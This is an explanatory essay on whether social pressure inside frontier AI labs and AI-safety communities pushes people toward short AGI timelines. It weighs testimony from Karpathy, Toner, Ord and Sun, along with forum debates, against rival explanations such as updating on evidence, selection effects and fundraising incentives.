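# Social pressure toward short AI timelines inside frontier labs and AI-safety communities

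## What short and long timelines mean, and the claim that the taboo reversed

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Timelines are important to the staff of the companies that train the most capable models, and to the researchers, funders and writers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. Both groups use them to decide what to work on, what to fund and how strongly to warn others. For years, a member of either group who expected AGI soon risked looking foolish. Since about 2022, some of them have said that this has reversed, and that it is now awkward to admit expecting AGI to be far off. Most of the direct evidence for this claim is testimony, and the claim is hard to state precisely, partly because the dates that count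 as "soon" and "far off" have changed.

### One forecast, several true sentences

Properly stated, a timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive. A hypothetical forecaster in October 2026 might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2050. She could say both that "AGI by 2029 is plausible", since a one-in-four chance is too large to dismiss, and that "AGI is probably more than five years away". If her probability rises evenly between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034, it reaches only about 34% by October 2031, leaving about 66% for later.

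She nonetheless considers the nearest years the most likely. She gives each year up to 2029 a probability of about 8%, each year from then to 2034 about 5%, and each later year less than 2%. A quarter of the total probability is on dates after 2050 or on "never". Her peak, median and tail therefore fall in different decades, or nearly so.

Real forecasts have this shape too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate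 of scientific progress, is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Some people stress that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter so much, while others stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few, and both claims are true on Ord's distribution.

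This matters for any argument about social pressure, because a forecaster who wants to fit in can do so without lying or changing her mind. She can quote the 25% figure to one audience and the median to another.

### How "long" shrank

"Short" and "long" are relative labels with no fixed number of years attached. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, described how people used the terms before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines answered that they saw no evidence of it coming within, say, 30 years. Even a small probability needed a long defence. Toner points to a 2016 post whose author took 8,500 words to justify a better than 10% chance of such AI by 2036.

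People were already disputing the labels "short" and "long" by 2021, when Kokotajlo asked readers of the forum LessWrong, in *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away?*, to describe the coming decade if they had "long (i.e. 20+ year) timelines". The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that calling 20 years long privileged a radical position and gave readers a mistaken impression of consensus. Kokotajlo answered that the people he considered reasonable had medians between 2 and 40 years away, and that calling ten years "short" implied a consensus just as much. Ngo cited the most comprehensive investigation he knew of, which put the median about 35 years away and 35% of the probability beyond 50 years. He also warned of an information cascade, in which people copy earlier public statements and stop revealing their own evidence. They agreed to use numbers instead of either word,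 and Kokotajlo edited his question to say so.

The advice did not catch on. By 2025 some writers had lowered the line between short and long timelines to about ten years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi complained that people working to reduce existential risk overemphasise plans for AGI in under ten years at the expense of plans for a later arrival. Toner found that the timelines of both industry leaders and traditional sceptics fell between three and twenty years. Others reserved "long" for later dates. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also ties "long timelines" to 2045, but for fully automated AI research.

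A forecast of 2038 shows how the terms have drifted. In 2021 it was 17 years away and counted as short in the usage Toner recalls. In 2026 it is only 12 years away, but it counts as long by Tsvi's cutoff. A report that "people with long timelines feel uncomfortable here" therefore means little unless it says how many years count as long.

### The people concerned

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI-safety community is a looser group, and many of its members came to the subject through LessWrong or through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Much of the community is based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Oxford was another centre while the Future of Humanity Institute operated there. Insiders call someone who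 takes the near arrival of AGI seriously "AGI-pilled".

People and money move between the frontier labs and the AI-safety communities. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before founding a forecasting organisation, and Toner came to OpenAI's board from policy research. Holden Karnofsky, long a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to the president of Anthropic. A commenter in a 2022 LessWrong thread quoted him as saying that the couple's equity in the company gave him as strong a conflict of interest as he could have. A person's employer, funder, friends and readers may all know one another, so if an unpopular forecast does them harm, it could affect their work, funding and friendships at once. Good evidence also spreads quickly through these ties, so we can't tell from the ties alone whether social pressure or evidence is at work.

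The circle is also small. A commenter on Toner's Effective Altruism Forum essay objected that long timelines had shortened only among people she knew in tech. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

### The older stigma

People inside the circle used to fear that laughter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI. Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, took him to mean that no future development would make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. In his exchange with Ngo, Kokotajlo wrote that people with timelines under 15 years often kept them private or were deliberately evasive about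 their arguments, and that the broader public thought short timelines crazier and weirder than long ones. If such people keep quiet, the published forecasts come mostly from those who expect later dates, and a reader who averages them will get a date that is too late. Kokotajlo thought cascades of this sort had lengthened timelines in his community, though he called his evidence weak. He also named a motive for holding back that has little to do with shame, the fear that a good argument for early AGI would also serve as advice on how to build it.

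Yudkowsky has since gone further, charging in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that, before ChatGPT, median timelines of 30 years or more controlled Open Philanthropy's grants and publicity. His main evidence was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, with a median about 30 years away. Ord replied with a record from 2017, when he had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves without seeing one another's. Their eight medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of these was 2034, then 17 years away. Another commenter recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than the median in Cotra's report.

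A private median of 17 years in 2017 and a published median of 30 years in 2020 are consistent with the idea that public forecasts were later than private ones. But the two medians came from different people using different methods, and the private one covered only eight colleagues. The Oxford exercise is also evidence against a strong version of the old taboo, because a median under 20 years was the ordinary answer, at least inside that institute.

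### When the reversal is supposed to have happened

In early April 2022, a LessWrong user posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). A week of new AI results, including Google's language model PaLM, prompted the post. The user thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and wanted EA's leaders to shift the movement to advocacy among AI experts, aimed at limiting computing power. The economics blog Marginal Revolution linked to the post the same month in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022).

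On 10 April the author withdrew it as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised. The author retracted the call for an alarm, no longer expecting it to produce a coordinated effort, but did not retract the probabilities.

The replies show what people could say at that date. One commenter strongly disagreed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought Karnofsky's published estimates for "transformative" AI were reasonable, if a bit short. Those estimates were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The commenter received a polite reply listing prominent people who worried about AI. Another reader thanked the sceptic for disagreeing in public. When asked what had been so alarming in the new papers, the author gave only a sketch, to avoid giving irresponsible readers a research plan. Three years later a reader returned to write that "the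 post was right, and the pushback was wrong", adding that ChatGPT had appeared a month after the retraction. It actually appeared more than seven months after, in November 2022.

OpenAI followed ChatGPT with GPT-4 in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to pause training stronger systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Once the people building the systems had signed it, it became hard to call the worry eccentric. But the statement contained no date, so someone who expected AGI in 2060 could sincerely sign it.

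The labs' leaders gave dates a little later. *The Case for AGI by 2030*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how their views changed over a few months around the end of 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI went from expecting progress to continue to being confident that his company knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two to three years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved from "as soon as 10 years" to probably three to five. An employee at any of the three labs who expected AGI in 2045 now disagreed with the chief executive.

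None of this shows that the taboo reversed. The events of 2022 and 2023 are much better evidence that the old stigma against short timelines faded than that a new stigma against long ones replaced it. Showing a new stigma would require evidence of people who were penalized for holding later dates, or who feared they would be.

### Three claims and their rivals

What people assert when they say the taboo reversed is really three things, and each could be true while the next is false.

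The weakest claim is that pressure exists, meaning that someone in these groups who gives a long timeline loses standing, a job or a grant, or expects to. Testimony can do much to establish this. *Enough about AI timelines* hints at something like this when it suggests that people are drawn to the subject so that they can have the "right" answer, though wanting to be right is different from fearing being shunned.

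A further claim is that pressure changes what people say. It might make them keep quiet, choose the earlier of two dates they could honestly give, or state a view they do not hold, which social scientists call preference falsification. Evidence for this would be a gap between what people say under their own names and what the same people say anonymously or bet on.

The strongest claim is that social pressure changes what people believe and makes their forecasts less accurate. But if most forecasters expect AI too late, a group that pressures its members to expect it sooner could improve their forecasts, even though the members would hold their beliefs for bad reasons. Evidence that conformity shaped a belief does not show that the belief is wrong, so the forecasting record has to be examined separately.

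Other explanations compete with all three and require no social pressure. The most obvious is that people looked at the evidence and updated. Benjamin Todd (2025), of 80,000 Hours, compared five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, which pressure inside a few labs and forums could hardly have caused. Progress also outpaced respectable forecasts. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AIs did so in July of that year. Evidence explains why the groups moved in the same direction better than it explains why insiders and physicists still differ so much, unless the insiders know or understand something that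 the physicists do not.

It is sometimes impossible for outsiders to tell whether evidence or social pressure changed someone's timelines. One forecaster who had offered bets against short timelines wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that people had begun to see him as "a long AI timelines guy", which he had never intended. In the same post, he announced a substantial move towards shorter timelines and gave technical reasons for it. Those reasons may fully explain the change, but someone glad to lose the label would have written much the same post.

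Selection is another rival explanation to pressure, because who joins and who leaves can make a group differ from the outside world even if no one inside changes what they say. In TIME's 2023 profile of Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder described telling job applicants how soon AGI could arrive, and what risks it might pose, to see how they reacted. If applicants who find such talk absurd go elsewhere, the remaining staff will have short timelines from their first day. Following the same people over time would help distinguish selection from pressure by showing whether they arrived with short timelines or adopted them later. The distinction would still be imperfect, because an applicant who guesses what the interviewer wants to hear is already under some pressure.

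Some people deliberately focus on early scenarios because they think their work has more leverage there, as a reply to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum argued. Leverage is how much difference their work would make if AGI came at a given time, not how likely that time is. A visitor who hears a research team talk all day about 2028 may think the team expects AGI that year, when it has only chosen to prepare for that possibility. Asking team members for their median estimates would usually clear this up, if they feel free to answer.

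## Reports from people in and around frontier labs

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI in about ten years (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. At the time of the interview he was running Eureka, an education start-up. He was freer to answer than most because no frontier lab employed him, but he presumably also knew less than the labs' own staff about their unreleased models.

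### Karpathy's ten years

Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for an AI agent that a manager would choose over a human employee or intern. He used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex daily and called these coding agents extremely impressive. But they did not remember what he told them, and he thought they lacked the intelligence to do an employee's work. When Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out.

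His experience with self-driving cars had shaped that intuition. In about 2014 a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later he considered it far from finished. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the first. In five years at Tesla his team got through two or three nines.

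Karpathy had also recently found coding agents of little help in writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small imitation of ChatGPT. For instance, he had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Patel pointed out that the usual story of a sudden leap to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) begins with AI automating AI research. Karpathy agreed that the agents' weakness at code nobody had written before was one reason his timelines were longer.

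This reasoning does not involve social standing. Karpathy mentioned other people's timelines only in an aside, calling his own ten-year timeline "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at a San Francisco AI house party or read on Twitter. Dan Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quoted the remark with approval. Taken literally, it means the party guests expected AGI within one or two years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because people in his own circle expected AGI in four to ten years, which would make Karpathy's timeline at most two and a half times as long as theirs. Karpathy may have been exaggerating for effect, or he may have taken "it could happen by 2027" for a median when the guest meant a one-in-ten chance. In either case, he was describing a local consensus and did not say that anyone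 had shunned him for disagreeing with it.

A journalist at Understanding AI got a similar impression that month at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. Many attendees were AGI-pilled, and few were sceptics. But the journalist, who does not think human-level AI is very close, appeared on a panel with Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype. Their inclusion suggests that scepticism was not taboo there, though a visiting journalist does not risk losing a job or grant in that community by expressing it.

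### How people took it

Karpathy's interview drew a strong reaction, mostly about money. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quoted the head of a prediction-market company, who thought nothing would burst the bubble if the interview didn't. A podcast host said the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". At the time, Sam Altman was predicting that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. Karpathy replied on X that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline. None of the people Roytburg quoted blamed him for giving the estimate.

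Karpathy's long timeline also did not keep him out of a lab whose leader had a very short one. In May 2026, seven months after the interview, he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, which carries out the large training runs behind its models (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, about eight years before Karpathy's date. His hiring is weak evidence about anyone else, because he is one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, and a lab may overlook in him what it would hold against a new graduate. He had also changed his mind about a good deal by then.

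### What he changed his mind about

Karpathy's way of coding changed within about two months of the interview. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions swapped, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post reproduced in Simon Willison's *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* links the shift to two models released that winter, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2. By March he had not written a line of code in months, according to Ma (2026), *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, which cites another podcast.

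Retellings have exaggerated Karpathy's reversal. Wiblin (2026) describes him going from calling agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months, and according to the headline in The Decoder, he called them useless in October. But in the October interview, he said agents were very good at routine code and had helped him with Rust, a programming language he did not know well. Later, he still told anyone whose code mattered to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking.

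He changed his mind about five months before he joined Anthropic, because of what happened on his own computer, so a lab salary is a poor explanation. He was still reading the same Twitter timeline, but he had disagreed with it in October, and the models had changed since then.

None of these later statements gives a new date for AGI. Karpathy, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in October 2026 that a "small sliver" of professionals were feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most saw only a modest benefit. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, which reports the post, gives no AGI date from him either. His timeline has probably shortened, since the agents' failure at unfamiliar code was one of his reasons for a long one. But better coding does not by itself give a model lasting memory or complete the "march of nines" toward reliability, so his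 change of mind about agents does not show that he has retracted his ten-year estimate.

### Fundraising, shares and recruits

Karpathy also suggested that financial motives partly explained why other people's dates were so early. He said in the interview that the industry was pretending its models were better than they were, and that "maybe they're trying to fundraise". Later he said, "A lot of it is honestly just fundraising", and that people were also converting attention into money on the internet, though he then softened this to "may be". He named no company and did not claim that anyone had admitted it to him. He said that he had often seen reputable people get their timelines wrong, which is a reason to doubt their dates but doesn't explain why they chose them.

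Fundraising is also different from social pressure. An executive who tells investors that AGI is three years away may believe it or may be exaggerating to get their money, but she isn't doing it out of fear of what her colleagues will think. Social pressure could come later, among the staff. If employees hold shares whose price depends on investors expecting AGI soon, an employee who says in public that it is 20 years away could lower the value of her colleagues' shares, which gives them a reason to want her to stop. They also have a reason to want the early date to be true, and this may affect what they believe even if nobody pressures them.

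Recruitment also favors short timelines. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, and helping to build AGI within a few years is a better offer than working on the early stages of a 30-year project. The offer appeals most to people who already expect AGI soon, so this is partly a selection effect too.

From these incentives we can infer the direction of any bias in a lab's forecasts, but not its size. Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI company leaders had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, but "only a little". If fundraising inflated their predictions for that period, it did not inflate them much. However, executives may be more careful with predictions about the next year and a half, which are easier to check than predictions about the date of AGI.

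### What a lab lets its staff publish

A company can also influence which of its researchers' opinions the public hears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who called the firm's review process an "enormous apparatus". Policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a piece would look, and he said this affected which projects people were willing to take on. A former researcher at the company told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing the downsides.

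Of all the lab testimony, this comes closest to describing punishment. The former employee asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. But he was talking about publication review, and neither he nor the former researcher mentioned timelines. Reviewers might have easily passed a paper arguing that AGI is 30 years away, since it doesn't warn of any harm, or they might have objected because it could embarrass a company that was raising money on the opposite assumption. The publication also has an interest here, as the article discloses, because its primary funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

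If reviewers did treat long timelines as bad news, they could mislead outsiders without changing any researcher's mind. For example, a lab might have equal numbers of researchers who expect AGI before 2032 and after 2040, with both groups writing the same number of papers. If reviewers approved every paper that assumed the early date and a quarter of those that assumed the late one, four fifths of the published papers would assume the early date. A reader would reasonably conclude that nearly everyone at the lab agreed. A new recruit who read the same papers might conclude that too, and decide to keep quiet about expecting AGI in 2045.

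### Soon, and good

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviews frontier-lab staff, both friends and strangers, off the record for about an hour each. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi what she had learned. According to the published summary of their conversation, "doomer", a word for someone who fears that AI will end in catastrophe, has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Sun said that people who want faster development had turned it into something close to a slur for a pessimist with no initiative, who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. Status goes to those who build something disruptive and boast about it. The summary's examples are Mechanize, a start-up that says it wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything".

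The insult "doomer" refers to someone's views on danger and caution, not to when they expect AGI. Many so-called doomers expect AGI very soon, which is part of why they are alarmed. If Sun is right, the favoured opinion in these circles is that AGI is coming soon and will be good. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2028 would feel out of place, and so might someone who expects nothing much until 2045, but for different reasons. If a survey measured only whether people felt able to "disagree about AI", its results would not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

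Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2045, co-founded Mechanize, a company that Silicon Valley admires. His case suggests that founders may not need to expect full automation soon to win that admiration, provided they are trying to bring it about.

Researchers were gloomier in private conversations with Sun than the fashionable view. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Almost all of them had no idea, and many said it was a scary time. The vast majority of the people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within the next few years, which she called a "quiet consensus". Preference falsification would produce this sort of gap between what people say at parties and what they say off the record. But these people were keeping quiet about how bad the near future might be, and Sun did not report anyone confiding that they expected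 AGI to take decades.

She thought the label mainly affected careers, by steering impressionable young people away from safety work and towards making AI more capable. She saw technical safety research as better protected, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm. But according to Transformer, the labs' leaders themselves warn openly of catastrophe, then argue that they must build the technology before someone worse does. Sun met the opposite pressure in her own work. When she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. A researcher who expects AGI in 2029 may therefore find that view unremarkable at work but have to defend it to a journalist.

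The discomfort Sun reports is mostly other people's. She interviewed people she knew or could reach, and outsiders can't check what they said. That is a reasonable trade-off for candour, but it means we can't tell from her account whether the attitudes she describes are typical of a lab's several thousand employees.

### Where the respectable view stops

An anonymous survey would not detect all social pressure, because people can absorb an opinion from those around them and then hold it sincerely. One commenter on LessWrong accused much of the AI industry of this. The commenter argued that the term "AGI-pilled" fails to distinguish people who try to work out for themselves what advanced AI will be like from people who follow "prestige gradients", adopting whatever view currently earns respect. The commenter thought that most machine-learning researchers now willing to talk about AGI did so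 because it had become socially acceptable.

One commenter wrote that many researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were happy to discuss AGI but did not take seriously superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The commenter described those ideas as "still socially weird". Staff at Anthropic took them more seriously, which the commenter thought helped the company catch up with its older rivals.

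This explanation has some merit. Someone who had reasoned their way to expecting AGI would naturally wonder what happens the year after. If a whole profession stops wondering just where the subject becomes embarrassing, embarrassment is a good guess at the reason. But people can also stop there for technical reasons. Karpathy told Patel that he saw recursive self-improvement as a process under way since the beginning of computing, with better compilers and code editors helping programmers write better software. He expected AI to continue this gradual process, with economic growth staying at about 2% a year. He may be wrong, but he had plainly considered the idea and did not find it weird.

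The commenter did not quote anyone who admitted to following the crowd, and the claim praises independent thinking, which LessWrong readers would like to see in themselves. If the claim is true, social pressure at those labs would have shortened people's forecasts for AGI while lengthening the same people's forecasts for the time from AGI to superintelligence. "Pressure toward short timelines" would describe only the first effect.

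### A forecast as a schedule

Social pressure might also change when AGI actually arrives. In another LessWrong post, a writer describes seeing people compare Anthropic's progress with the predictions in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, and asking some of the company's employees to promise not to treat it as a target. The employees reacted as if they had been called cowardly or easily swayed and listed reasons not to worry, but the writer came away more worried.

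The post is about what the author calls passive social pressure. Most people notice when someone is pushing them and can push back, but they are much worse at noticing a shared sense of what is normal, because nobody is pushing. One of the author's examples is Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. The author thinks it held almost perfectly for 30 years because the industry treated it as a schedule. Chip designers would have sworn they tried just as hard when they were ahead of schedule as when they were behind, but the author is nearly certain they were wrong. On this view, few people at Anthropic would need to have read *AI 2027* to feel this pressure. It would be enough for executives to know its dates and to know that outsiders were tracking progress against them.

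A commenter objected that labs that thought they were behind the scenario's schedule were already trying as hard as they could. The commenter also suspected that a model of a given size and training compute has a ceiling that more ambition won't raise. The author found this somewhat reassuring but pointed out that the Anthropic employees had given different reasons.

The objection seems right about labs that are behind. A target can only speed up people who could be working harder, and companies racing one another probably have little room to do so. A lab that was ahead might still relax, and then the scenario would be slowing progress down. The only evidence that any of this has happened is one argument with a few employees. But if labs did set their pace by *AI 2027*, its dates would come true partly because so many people in the industry had read it, and its accuracy would be weaker evidence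 of good reasoning.

### The employee nobody quotes

None of these people describes a lab employee who lost a job, a promotion or a friend for expecting AGI late, and none says they changed their own timeline to fit in. Even if such cases were common, they would be hard to collect. An employee who hides a long timeline from her manager has good reason to hide it from a journalist too, and even the man who described OpenAI's publication review would not give his name. Complaints about conformity spread more easily, as Karpathy's joke about house parties did, while people rarely write about friendly disagreements over timelines.

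Testimony can show that some people in and around the labs feel pressure about what they say, and that some of them see a local consensus on early dates. Finding out how many employees keep a later date to themselves would require comparing the median forecasts they give under their own names with those they give anonymously. Even that comparison wouldn't show whether working at a lab had changed what they believe. An employee who gave 2029 both times might have given 2040 if she had spent the past three years working somewhere else.

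## Reports from AI-safety communities, and the replies

AI-safety researchers argue about timelines in public far more than lab employees do. Many of these arguments are on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers can vote on posts and reply at length. When someone there complains of conformity, we can see how others responded, which is rarely possible when the complaint is made inside a company.

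### An accusation from 2019

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay about the pressures that push people to predict AGI too early. She argued that such predictions attract funding, and that nobody can check them because the people making them often keep their reasons secret, saying that publishing the reasons would help someone build AGI sooner. Fear that DeepMind or China would build AGI first gave them another excuse for secrecy, and Taylor thought this fear rested more on scary stories than on evidence. She also accused AI experts of discounting public critics of deep learning such as Gary Marcus. To show how far the distortion had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", runaway growth in machine intelligence, within ten years.

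One commenter objected to the word "scam" because people can honestly report reasoning that is unconsciously biased. Taylor replied that she did not know how conscious Bernie Madoff had been of lying to his investors, only that he had run a pyramid scheme. The commenter also complained that she had listed the biases on only one side. Anyone could list the family habits and campaign advertisements that lead Americans to support the Democratic Party, but the list would prove little without a matching one for the Republicans. The commenter suggested that it would be more useful to ask AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. That would be a good test for open pressure, but it would miss the unconscious kind that Taylor had in mind.

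Taylor accepted that some pressure favoured mainstream opinion, which then meant medium or long timelines, but she said she couldn't have written an equally strong essay about it without lying. Another commenter did make that case, arguing that AI researchers who had lived through "AI winters", when funding dried up after a period of hype, feared another one and treated long timelines as the scientifically respectable view. The commenter linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. It is hard to believe that long timelines were taboo among AI researchers in 2019 if four of the best known were openly giving them. But Taylor was at least as worried about executives and LessWrong's own readers, whom the commenter's list does not cover.

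One of Taylor's examples also failed to support her case. Someone whose tweet about Marcus she had quoted replied that the two were friends, that Marcus spoke optimistically about AGI in the fairly near future, and that they often argued about this because the tweeter was considerably more sceptical. Taylor apologised and added a note. Another commenter said people were annoyed with Marcus partly because he seemed to claim credit for having said things first. So people could attack a critic of deep learning without defending short timelines.

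The exchange about secrecy was more even. A MIRI employee, who stressed that he was not speaking for MIRI, argued that some reasons are dangerous to share, such as a belief that two particular techniques would work well together. A reader proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities and say what share of their reasoning they were withholding. The employee thought that revealing even a strategy could give away technical facts, and used the Space Shuttle as an example. Its official justification, that it would save money, was obviously implausible, so the Soviets inferred that it had a secret purpose and built a copy. The story supports Taylor at least as well, because the Soviets trusted that the Americans had a good reason they weren't sharing, when there was no secret purpose.

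Six years later, one of the original commenters returned to the thread and admitted having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, saying that the AI boosters of 2019 had been "directionally correct", whatever their incentives. Taylor may have described those incentives accurately, but readers who inferred from them that AI would disappoint would have been wrong.

### From fraud to insularity

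After 2022 the usual accusation was milder. In April 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Most of the reasons were technical or economic, such as that AI models were failing visual puzzles almost anyone could solve and that AI had not clearly raised productivity. But the writer also called the people promoting early dates insular and intolerant of nonconformity, and compared them to a subculture whose members were "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other".

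This post had a positive net score of 46 and 54 comments, which is some evidence that long timelines were not taboo on the forum. The score does not mean that readers agreed, and upvoting anonymously carries no social risk. But the writer had insulted the forum's regulars and predicted that they were wrong, and they still replied at length. Many of the comments disagreed, mostly about what the puzzles measured and how quickly models were improving on them. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Another reader called the writer "disingenuous" for listing seven models with scores of 0.0%, objecting that two of them had scored 0.8% and 1.5% and that only one was a reasoning model, the kind trained to work through a problem in steps. The writer found this needlessly hostile, and the reader answered that the paragraph about the community had been needlessly hostile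 too.

The most useful reply came from a researcher who doubts that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, will ever become AGI. He had recently discussed his doubts with about two dozen AI-safety researchers at an effective-altruism conference in the Bay Area. Practically everyone was so interested in his reasons that he got tired of repeating them. Most understood his argument and had substantive objections. But several newcomers to the field had apparently never considered that foundation models might not become AGI, and some did not seem to know that AI research included anything else.

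The writer cited the newcomers as proof of insularity. Another commenter replied that nothing in the account showed intolerance and that most of it showed the opposite. Both were right, because a community can be insular without being intolerant. A newcomer who has met only one view will hold it without being pressured to, and if she then finds a dissenter fascinating, she is not enforcing a taboo. However, the researcher's disagreement was about method rather than timelines. He thought an obscure idea might become a dominant technology within about five years, so he was not asking anyone to accept that AGI was decades away.

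A later post on the same forum described how such insularity might sustain itself. People who already feel that AGI is close are the most likely to join the field. As they become senior, they set research agendas and award grants to projects that fit their outlook, and newcomers adopt it in turn. The author thought that members tended to dismiss outsiders as people who hadn't engaged with the arguments, reasoned badly, were evil or were coping with fear, but warned that the post was "based on vibes" from several years of contact with people in AI safety. The post had a score of 41. One reader called it incisive, and another, new to the field, said it matched their first impressions and asked those who had voted to disagree for counterarguments. The only critic to comment said it did not fit the wider AI-safety community, because since starting work in the field they had heard many people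 describe the events in question as likely enough to worry about, not as almost certain. The author agreed and limited the claim to effective altruists working on AI safety.

The closest thing to a report of hidden dissent appeared on LessWrong, under a post complaining of overreactions to a paper by METR, a non-profit that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The post's author was surprised that apparently no one else was making the same obvious point. A commenter suspected that more people agreed with the author than it seemed, but found the group's belief in early AGI very hard to shift, even in long conversations. The commenter blamed fear, arguing that people who think AGI may come in two years and will probably kill everyone find it hard to discuss the matter calmly, and that anxious people in close contact make one another more anxious. The author accepted this and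 regretted the post's combative tone.

The commenter named none of these silent sympathisers. If they exist, they may be keeping quiet out of tact toward someone who is frightened, rather than out of fear for their own standing. Either way, the frightened person would seldom hear the other side.

### Houses, hiring and grants

The field's close social ties would make it easy for people to pressure one another without intending to. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues and lovers who work in the same office or at a frontier lab. Some researchers live with, date and spend time online with only one another. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and the article warns that people there may mistake groupthink for truth.

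Suppose a researcher in Berkeley expects AGI in 2045, but her housemates expect it by 2030, and one of them is dating the person who will assess her next grant application. Even without any threat, she may keep her view to herself because dinner is more pleasant when the subject doesn't come up. An academic with the same view might feel just as awkward at a department party, but strangers would probably assess her grant application.

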